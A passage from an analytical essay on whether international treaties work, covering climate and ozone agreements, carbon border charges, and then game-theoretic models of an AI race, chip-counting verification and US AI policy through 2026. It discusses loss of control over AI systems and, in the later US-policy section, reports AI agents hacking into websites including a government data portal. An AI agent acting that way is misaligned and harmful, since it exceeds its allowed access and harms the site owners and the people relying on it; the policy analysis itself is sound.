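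As with Kyoto, a treaty can also get credit for cuts that its members would have made anyway. Human rights treaties can instead look less effective than they are, because a repressive government may sign for the diplomatic rewards and carry on as before. In 2005, the political scientist Jana von Stein warned that treaties may merely screen for countries already inclined to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract willing countries and hold them to their commitments.

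The most serious weakness is that only five of the 53 treaties were environmental, while Noémie Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, puts the number of international environmental agreements at around 3,600.

### The case for penalties

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four ways treaties hold members to account: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures (hearing grievances), and enforcement (punishing members that break the rules, for example by fining or expelling them). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in those fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

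The evidence only partly supports that advice. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that enforcement mechanisms were present in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties, and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the finding depends on two treaties, and nobody can separate the effect of their penalties from everything else they had in common. Governments may also accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply.

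Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. This is probably because members can enforce a trade treaty themselves. If one country raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs only on that country's goods. Countries can't punish a climate treaty violator by emitting more carbon dioxide, because the emissions would affect every country. Even trade treaties have limits. The pooled studies all predate 2025, when the United States raised tariffs far above the ceilings it had accepted at the World Trade Organization.

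Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing. They were much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent from the date a treaty took legal force, Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He thinks negotiating changes governments' attitudes. But a government may equally sign after it has decided to change course, as many did with the first cuts in CFCs.

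Stronger institutional performance also seems to help. Böhmelt (2026), in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, followed six international environmental organisations and the countries they worked in from 2008 to 2018. When an organisation performed better by its own standards, fine-particle pollution in those countries fell. Going from the worst performance to the best lowered the predicted level from 26.3 to about 25.5 micrograms per cubic metre, or 3%. Organisations with more freedom from their member governments did better. The result held when Böhmelt allowed for countries choosing which bodies to join, but the improvement is small, and none of the six organisations had to stop a member from abandoning a costly promise.

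### Tariffs on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons treaty restrict trade with outsiders, but only in the chemicals they cover and some products containing them. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that a club of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stayed out, even on goods whose production caused no emissions.

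Suppose that in the ten-country example each member's tariffs cost every outsider $5. Before tariffs, cutting emissions still leaves a country $30 worse off than abstaining. With three members, an outsider loses only $15 in tariffs and stays out. With seven, it would lose $35, so the remaining three countries join. No country then wants to leave, because it would save $30 but lose $45 in tariffs. A club of this kind grows only if it starts with enough members.

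Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join a climate club at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no club held together. At $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff left participation far from complete, because regions saved so much by staying out. The tariff therefore works best at modest carbon prices, but Europe's carbon price is already far above $25.

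Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wanted to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. The assumption may be more realistic than it sounds, since few countries besides China and Canada retaliated when the United States put tariffs of at least 10% on most of the world in 2025. But the episode also shows that whichever country has the larger market can use trade penalties for any purpose. Months later, American threats of port fees and sanctions helped stop a carbon price on shipping.

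No government has tried Nordhaus's tariff. The G7 countries launched a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it is a discussion forum with no penalties. The United States and the European Union spent two years negotiating a joint tariff scheme against dirty steel and aluminium, and missed their October 2023 deadline.

### Europe's border charge

The EU's border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is the nearest thing to a real trial. It applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Since October 2023 importers have had to report the emissions from making these goods, and since January 2026 they have been liable to pay for them. The charge per tonne follows the price of an EU emissions allowance, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

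That deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. A foreign mill might emit 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide making steel and sell a tenth of that steel to Europe. At €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge is €1,600, which the importer pays and, we assume, passes back to the mill. If the mill's own government introduces a carbon price of €30 a tonne, the mill pays €6,000 at home and only €1,000 to the EU.

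The government has therefore kept €600 that would have gone to Europe. But the mill pays €5,400 more than before, because the domestic price also applies to the nine tenths of its steel sold outside Europe. A government can keep the €600 without provoking opposition by charging only for steel bound for Europe. The mill can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, but neither response does much to reduce emissions.

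Nordhaus had rejected charges of this kind for a similar reason, that they cover only the emissions in traded goods, which are a small part of most countries' total. Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour reached the same conclusion with a more detailed trade model in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025). In their model, carbon border charges barely reduced global emissions, while a club that used tariffs to punish free riders reduced them a great deal.

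Several countries have nonetheless extended carbon pricing since the EU adopted the charge. Türkiye, which sends about two fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and its officials openly linked the law to the border charge. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. India set emissions targets for heavy industries under a new trading scheme, Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market, and Japan made emissions trading compulsory for large companies from April 2026. Britain plans its own border charge from 2027.

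It is hard to say how much of this the EU caused. Its influence is clearest in Türkiye. But China had listed steel, cement and aluminium for its carbon market in 2017, years before the EU proposed the charge. In 2025 a Chinese allowance cost roughly a tenth as much as a European one, so paying for it reduces what an exporter owes the EU by only about a tenth.

The charge is still small. European producers lose only 2.5% of their free allowances in 2026, so importers pay for a similarly small share of emissions, and neither group pays in full until 2034. Importers can't buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and the EU promised the United States in August 2025 that it would look for "additional flexibilities". If large trading partners win exemptions, the pressure will fall mainly on countries like Türkiye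 that can't negotiate one.

### Paying others to join

Tariffs on countries that stay out of an agreement and payments to those that join both make joining more attractive. The best-known success with payments is the fund that brought China and India into the ozone treaty.

In the ten-country example, no country gains enough from another's cut to pay for it alone. Two countries together would gain $40 from a third country's cut, more than the $30 the third would want for making it. But the other seven would benefit without paying, so each country would rather let others pay. Side payments can therefore solve the free-rider problem over making cuts, but they create another over who pays. This second problem is smaller when a few rich countries expect most of the benefit, as with ozone.

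Governments don't always meet their climate commitments on time. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they didn't reach that amount until 2022. At the 2024 COP in Baku they promised at least $300 billion a year by 2035, although poorer countries had asked for more than a trillion.

Payments can work when the payer ties them to results. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million if it kept deforestation low. Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt (2019) compared Guyana with a weighted mix of similar countries and found that the deal reduced Guyana's tree cover loss by 35% between 2010 and 2015. The losses rose again when the payments ended.

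Paying a polluter to stop can also reward pollution. Under Kyoto, companies in rich countries could buy credits from refrigerant factories in China and India that destroyed their HFC-23, a waste gas. The law professor Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that these credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. For a time, factories could earn more from destroying the gas than from selling the refrigerant, and some appear to have produced extra gas to destroy it. The EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

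A country that pays into a fund may object that the money also helps its competitors. When the fund buys new machinery for a Chinese refrigerator factory, the factory becomes more modern as well as cleaner. Paying countries could tolerate this in 1990, when China's economy was smaller than Italy's.

### Fewer countries at the table

China, the United States, India and the European Union produce just over half of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among these four could do more than most treaties with 190 parties. It would also be easier to write, because fewer parties could object and weaken the text.

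Hoffman and colleagues found some support for this. Effects tended to shrink as the negotiating forum grew, and Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among about five countries or fewer did better than those with hundreds of signatories. However, the effective treaties mostly came from economic bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization. Small groups often negotiate about money and large ones about human rights, so the difference may be due to the subject rather than the size of the group. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, reports that some scholars emphasize how far the members' interests already agree.

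Small climate groups have a discouraging record. In 2005 the United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea formed the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which Canada later joined. The members produced about half of the world's emissions, but they set no binding limits and ended the partnership in 2011. The most useful small agreement was probably the one between the United States and China in November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national targets together. It helped make the Paris Agreement possible, but it bound neither country and did not last beyond the next American presidential election.

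Keeping the group small makes bargaining easier, but it doesn't change what each member gains by cheating. It also makes each departure more damaging, as the naval powers found when Japan left their treaty.

### When nobody knows where the cliff is

Real treaties differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate what made one succeed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied one thing at a time in a laboratory. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or give to the group. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each to give, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If a group gave fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" took €15 from each player. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount before deciding, but the pledges were not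 binding.

When the players knew the threshold, most groups avoided the catastrophe. If each player gives 15 chips, at a cost of €6, the group just reaches the threshold of 150. A player who then keeps back one chip saves €1 but loses €15, so the players only need to trust one another to act in their own interest. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere between €10 and €20, made little difference.

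In other groups, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and the players learned which only after giving their chips. Between those limits, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The player who gave it gained 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and the 5 that every chip paid. An expensive chip cost €1, so a selfish player would keep it, even though giving it was worth €2 to the group. Cooperation collapsed as players proposed too little, pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. Groups usually gave fewer than 100 chips, which made the catastrophe certain.

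Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a second experiment, published in 2014. Groups often cooperated again once the uncertainty was small enough, but smaller reductions did not help.

The climate looks more like the uncertain game. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet could begin an irreversible collapse somewhere between 0.8°C and 3°C of warming. Governments have agreed on limits of 1.5°C and 2°C, but they know that nothing special happens between 1.9°C and 2.0°C, so each can let its own emissions run slightly too high.

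Like other laboratory games, this one leaves out coal companies, and its players were all equally rich, so it is better evidence about incentives than about governments. It suggests that certainty about what would set off a disaster could change a great deal, even though more certainty about how bad the disaster would be may change little.

### Waiting for a disaster

A disaster supplies some of that certainty, but it does great harm. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible now, and that a crisis may make them possible. They want governments to prepare for a crisis, though they don't wish for one.

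By their account, four things decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

- Leaders describe it as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure.
- Somebody has enough accepted authority to act quickly.
- Institutions already exist that can turn decisions into rules.
- The main countries' interests line up for long enough to make the rules stick.

Their strongest case is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, regulators understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers they needed. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers and agreed on Basel III, a set of rules that makes banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. This is restraint in the full sense, because a bank that follows the rules earns less in good years than a foreign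 rival that funds less of its lending this way.

Governments began to give more weight to national advantage again as memories of the 2008 financial crisis faded. Countries had agreed to apply the last part of Basel III by January 2023, but the United States missed the date. Britain then postponed its rules to 2027, saying it wanted to see what the Americans would do, and the EU delayed its rules on banks' trading for similar reasons.

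Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments negotiated two treaties through the existing International Atomic Energy Agency. These oblige countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders and to help one another afterwards. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations followed in 1994, but it leaves the standards largely to each country and has no penalties. Governments accepted duties to inform and assist much more readily than limits on their own reactors.

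WannaCry, a computer virus that locked users' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but Wilkinson and colleagues write that the attack led to little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

COVID-19 is harder to explain on their account. The harm reached every country, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate the response, yet countries mostly acted on their own. Their interests diverged particularly over supplies, since every vaccine dose a government kept at home served its own voters. The organisation's members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak and without the United States. They left one of the hardest parts, how to share samples of new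 pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, for later negotiation.

The paper's cases were chosen to illustrate different kinds of response, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to an agreement. Many crises have led to none. The European heatwave of 2003 killed about 70,000 people and did not produce stricter limits on emissions. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 changed American rules on offshore drilling but did not lead to a worldwide treaty.

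Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly when a crisis comes. Negotiators on biological weapons had such a text ready in 2001, but the United States rejected it in July. That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The United States did not reconsider, and in December its delegation proposed ending the negotiations for good.

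## Does the comparison with climate carry over to AI?

Climate policy is good evidence about AI only if the two problems are alike in the ways that make cooperation easy or hard. The table compares climate change with *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Cooperation on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that matter | Four large emitters and many smaller ones | Mainly the United States and China | Easier |
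| Who suffers | Mostly foreigners and later generations | In a catastrophe, everyone, including whoever caused it | Easier |
| Speed | Decades | Perhaps months or years | Harder |
| Agreement on the science | Strong | Weak | Harder |
| Reward for leading | Modest | Possibly enormous | Harder |
| Safe substitute | Increasingly cheap | None of equal ability | Harder |
| Verification | Fairly easy | Possible in part | Harder |

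Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading companies and, as a climate campaigner writes in *Notes from the other existential risk*, "a dozen or two states that matter". An agreement between two governments could cover most frontier AI development, and in Barrett's theory two patient countries can sustain full cooperation where three or more may fail. But the number of actors could grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

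The most important difference is who suffers. A minister who approves a coal power station will be dead before most of the damage occurs, and most of it will happen abroad. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, it could harm their own country, perhaps while the minister who approved it was still in office. Even a government that ignored foreigners and future generations would have a strong reason to prevent that. That reason is weaker for other dangers from AI. For example, a system that helps criminals attack foreign hospitals mostly harms people abroad.

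Governments took 23 years to get from the Framework Convention to the Paris Agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. Nobody knows whether progress will be that fast, but even if it took ten years, that would be quick by the standards of treaties.

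The country that leads in AI might hope for lasting economic and military superiority, whereas no country expected to dominate its rivals by burning more coal than they did. People also expect benefits from AI, such as new medicines, that nobody expected from coal.

A country that gives up coal can use solar power instead, but nobody knows how to build a system that matches frontier AI and is demonstrably safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes the success of the ozone treaty to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. Governments could offer similar financial help for AI now, but they can't create scientific consensus or a safe alternative by law.

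Five of the seven features make cooperation on AI harder. But if a catastrophe would do enough harm to the country that caused it, that could outweigh all five.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states are competing to develop a powerful AI system. If both race or both hold back, they split a prize of 100. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. Each state that races adds *r* to the probability of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 1,000.

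| | If *r* is 2% | If *r* is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 80 for the racer, –20 for the other | 20 for the racer, –80 for the other |
| Both race | 10 each | –110 each |

At 2%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with 10 each instead of 50. At 8%, each does better by holding back, even if the other races. The break-even point is 5%, because racing always wins a state another 50 of the prize and adds 1,000 × *r* to its expected damage.

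Both states would gain from joint restraint at any *r* above zero, because racing adds danger without increasing the prize. If *r* is below 5%, they need an agreement to get that gain, as the countries in the ten-country example did, but above 5% self-interest alone is enough.

So two equally selfish governments could disagree about racing because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 8%. Better evidence could change the first government's policy without making it care more about humanity. Evidence can do less to change climate policy in this way, because most countries bear so little of the damage from their own emissions.

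Concern for others still matters below the threshold. A government that gave its rival's losses the same weight as its own would never race, because anything it won would be the rival's loss.

The 5% threshold depends on invented numbers. If the prize were 500, the threshold would be 25%, so a government that believes the loser will be at its rival's mercy may accept a very large risk. If the loss from catastrophe were 10,000 and the prize were still 100, the threshold would be 0.5%.

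How the risks combine also matters. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is *r* whether one state races or both do, perhaps because both would make the same mistake. Once one state is racing, the other can no longer reduce the danger by holding back, so it gains 50 by joining in, however large *r* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a similar result, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision and each side acts on its fear of coming second.

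Above 5%, this version has two stable outcomes, because each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. The original example below 5% is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state is tempted to race even when it trusts the other to hold back. A trust dilemma is easier to solve, because the states only need to reassure each other that they will hold back.

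### Racing to the precipice

The states in this example either race or hold back, but a developer can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

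The danger grows with enmity and shrinks when skill matters more than taking risks. It also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. When enmity is 1 and capability varies between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

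Adding teams to the race usually makes a disaster more likely. It can make one less likely when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

More surprisingly, everyone is safer when teams don't know where they stand in the race. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. At full enmity, a leader 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because the next team could otherwise overtake it by skimping on safety. A leader at least 1 ahead takes no risks. Teams that don't know where they stand don't have this reason to take risks when the race is close.

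In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so the model is a poor guide to a government that fears extinction more than defeat. In the two-state example, the harm from a disaster is twenty times the value of a state's half of the prize. This difference helps explain why the model's teams run risks that would deter the two states.

### Later models of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause work on *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks, or to race at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race. If the states are evenly matched, both race when they consider a catastrophe less bad than a certain threshold, and both pause out of self-interest when they consider it worse than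 a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, the result may depend on trust.

In a fourth outcome, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind sees a chance to win and races. The two-state example leaves this outcome out because its states are identical. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind likewise led players to take risks. Convincing only the leader of the danger may therefore not be enough.

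The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of similar severity. If experts disagree this much, governments' estimates of the risk can easily fall on different sides of any threshold.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between companies. As in the 2013 model, each company races harder when it has more competitors. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to cover the last stretch to AI that outperforms every human scientist. A common rule that maximised their joint gains would slow them to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario,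 but the model also shows that one company's restraint achieves little because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

Gan's result on openness seems to contradict the one from 2013, but the two models concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, knowing that a rival is close makes a team reckless. In Gan's, companies that immediately published every finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So we can no longer assume that everyone is safer when companies know less about their rivals.

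### Counting chips

States that hold back only because they trust each other need a way to check on one another. Frontier AI is easier to monitor than most software because it requires huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a scheme that would limit the computing power developers may use to train a system, gather chips at fewer sites, restrict some research, and introduce international checks. As a first step, the United States and China could tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause goes further. Each side would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count the chips, and developers could train systems only in audited data centres.

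However, inspectors can't count the ideas that let developers train equally good systems with less computing power. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), training a system as good as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. A treaty that limited computing power would have to keep lowering its limits, or developers could build systems with forbidden capabilities while staying within them.

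Governments may also object to the inspections themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that even joint safety research could expose sensitive information or improve a rival's systems. American drug companies had a similar fear about inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

Even a good inspection scheme might not work for long. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a rival that began cheating after two years would need less than six months.

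The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worth its cost. These figures are illustrative, and a pause that also stopped the build-up of chips should last longer. This is much less of a problem for a climate treaty, because a country that secretly burns extra coal for two years gains little that its partners can't undo.

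### Is there a deal to design?

Leicht doubts that better designs would help. In a coordination problem, some arrangement would suit everyone, and clever negotiators can find it. He sees no such arrangement for AI because the main powers want different things.

In 2025, he argued that the United States needed little from other countries. It could regulate its own AI companies if it wanted to, and it didn't want anyone else to regulate them more. Washington would be suspicious of a Chinese proposal, and countries that depend on American chips would be wary of supporting it. Other governments have little leverage, and the countries leading in AI may see their proposals as an attempt to catch up.

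Leicht also argues that governments disagree about how much AI matters. An American export plan from the end of the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and reserved unlimited access to the best AI chips for the first. India and part of the European Union were in the second. Leicht takes their muted response as a sign that their diplomats didn't understand what was at stake.

Even if governments agreed today, he expects they would change their minds before a treaty was ready. Negotiators who start with fake videos and copyright may find after two years that their leaders now care about cyberattacks and military power, and no longer trust the bargain.

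Leicht therefore recommends preparing for narrow deals that could be made after something has gone wrong, much as the Chatham House researchers do. Experts would draft short proposals that leaders could adopt separately at an emergency summit, and would brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He admits that hurried diplomacy can go badly, citing the Treaty of Versailles.

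He is probably right that no treaty text can reconcile governments that want incompatible things. But what a government wants depends partly on what it believes. In the two-state example, a state's interest in racing disappears when its estimate of the risk passes 5%. A disaster could raise that estimate, but so could a worrying test result. Deals made in reaction to a disaster suit some dangers better than others. Leaders could still meet and agree on rules after a large AI-assisted cyberattack, but they might not be able to after losing control of an AI system. If a deal depends on counting chips, somebody has to develop a way to count them before the emergency summit.

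### Does deregulation buy an advantage?

Abiri, a law professor in China, questions whether a country gains national advantage by racing in the first place. He calls the case for it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race and deal with the dangers later. He argues that this makes sense only on three assumptions:

- **A durable lead:** a burst of speed now produces an advantage that rivals can't quickly erase.
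- **Costly rules:** safety regulation slows developers enough to affect the race.
- **A net gain in security:** being first protects a country more than hasty development endangers it.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a durable lead. The best American system was 9.26% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.70% ahead in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity. Discoveries spread through published research, freely available models and people who change jobs. But the comparison is old by the standards of AI, and it came from a leaderboard on which users vote for the answer they prefer. Users can rate two systems equally even when one is much better at scientific research or cyberwarfare.

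A short lead might also be enough to secure a lasting advantage. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, warns that AI could be a single-round contest in which the winner locks in its advantage. Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if a year's superiority were decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that it isn't obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. No past case settles this. But if discoveries do spread quickly, a leader that slows down also slows the followers who learn from it, so it loses less of its lead than it might fear.

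Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow developers is weaker. Companies in a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision raised 15% more funding, but such a scheme helps companies more than it restrains them. European investment in AI grew by 80% in 2024 despite the EU's AI Act, but none of the Act's main duties applied until 2025. To show that China regulates too, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment delayed a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months, which is a serious delay in a close race. He also relies on the Porter hypothesis, although Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that the savings from environmental rules don't usually cover their cost.

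Abiri's claim that the design of a rule matters is better supported. The median time to approve a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012, partly because regulators made it clearer what they needed. He concedes that badly designed rules slow companies down.

Regulation's effect on security depends on where the threat comes from. Abiri argues that hasty development spreads dangerous capabilities to criminals and rivals, and that rules such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders make those capabilities harder to misuse. Such rules hardly slow AI developers. But no domestic rule stops a foreign government from using its own AI in an attack, and a country that expects such an attack has reason to want capable systems for its defence.

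The case for deregulation needs all three assumptions, so it fails if any one is false. Abiri gives good reasons to doubt the first and shows that the third is false for at least some dangers, though he does not disprove the second. This may not change what governments do, because a race can continue as long as both sides believe the prize is real.

### Lost benefits and unproven risks

Some critics think early regulation would do too much harm even if every country complied. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a US-only moratorium on superintelligence would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement that bound both countries would address China's advantage but not the delay.

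Delay does harm, since some patients would die before a new treatment arrived. In the two-state example, suppose that delayed benefits reduce each state's payoff from joint restraint from 50 to 40. If both race, each gets 50 minus 2,000 × *r*. Joint restraint is then better only if *r* is above 0.5%, rather than at any risk above zero.

Regulation can stop short of a moratorium, however. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely try to win by neglecting safety, because regulators can reject their products and courts can make them pay for harm. Patients wait longer for new drugs but still get them. The comparison works best within one country, because no regulator could enforce such rules on both the United States and China.

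A related objection is that governments shouldn't give up large benefits because of risks that nobody has demonstrated. Scientists can measure how much the planet has warmed, but estimates of the risk from superintelligence rest on judgement about systems that don't exist yet. The researchers surveyed could be far too worried or not worried enough.

This is a good reason to avoid drastic limits that would be hard to reverse, but a weaker reason to do nothing. Without halting development, governments could track AI chips and find out what the newest systems can do, two of the measures in *The Closing Window*. If the danger turned out to be small, they would have lost little. Since racing tends to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues, governments may never see the evidence these critics ask for unless they require companies to disclose it.

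## Have governments put national advantage first in regulating AI?

Since the start of 2025, several governments have delayed, weakened or rejected rules for AI, often citing competition. But a weak AI law doesn't by itself show that a government put its own economy first. Ministers may doubt that the technology is dangerous, or not know how to write a rule that works. They may also be giving in to companies that would lose money under a stricter law, even if the country as a whole would gain from it.

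Many AI laws also have little to do with restraint, which protects other countries as well as the one that adopts it. A rule against biased hiring software, for example, protects job applicants at home. Delaying it may be a mistake, but the delay does little harm to people in other countries.

### The American case for speed

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, described a race in which the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

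Few governments have put national advantage first so openly. Yet the plan also directed federal agencies to test frontier AI for threats to national security, and to require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. These measures place little burden on AI developers and protect Americans, so even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have reason to adopt them.

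The administration has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. His reasons were that the United States was racing its adversaries for supremacy and that companies would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules.

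The second reason would hold even if China had no AI industry, but it would be more convincing if Congress had passed a national safety law to replace state laws. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, was still asking how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they regulated the industry, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

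Industry pressure explains part of the American policy. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against politicians who favour strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. Lack of expertise explains much less of it, because the government has its own centre for testing AI systems.

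By September 2026 Trump had more evidence of danger. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Trump nonetheless said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors.

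Trump seems to believe that the prize from AI is huge and the danger small. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". His administration now calls it "super intelligence", or SI, and *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told reporters after returning to Washington that "whoever wins SI wins". In models of an AI race, either belief can be enough to make a government race, so his words don't show what he would do if he thought a catastrophe likely.

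Trump also told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was blunter when reporters asked about AI talks with China. "We don't work for the global order," he said. "We work for the United States" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

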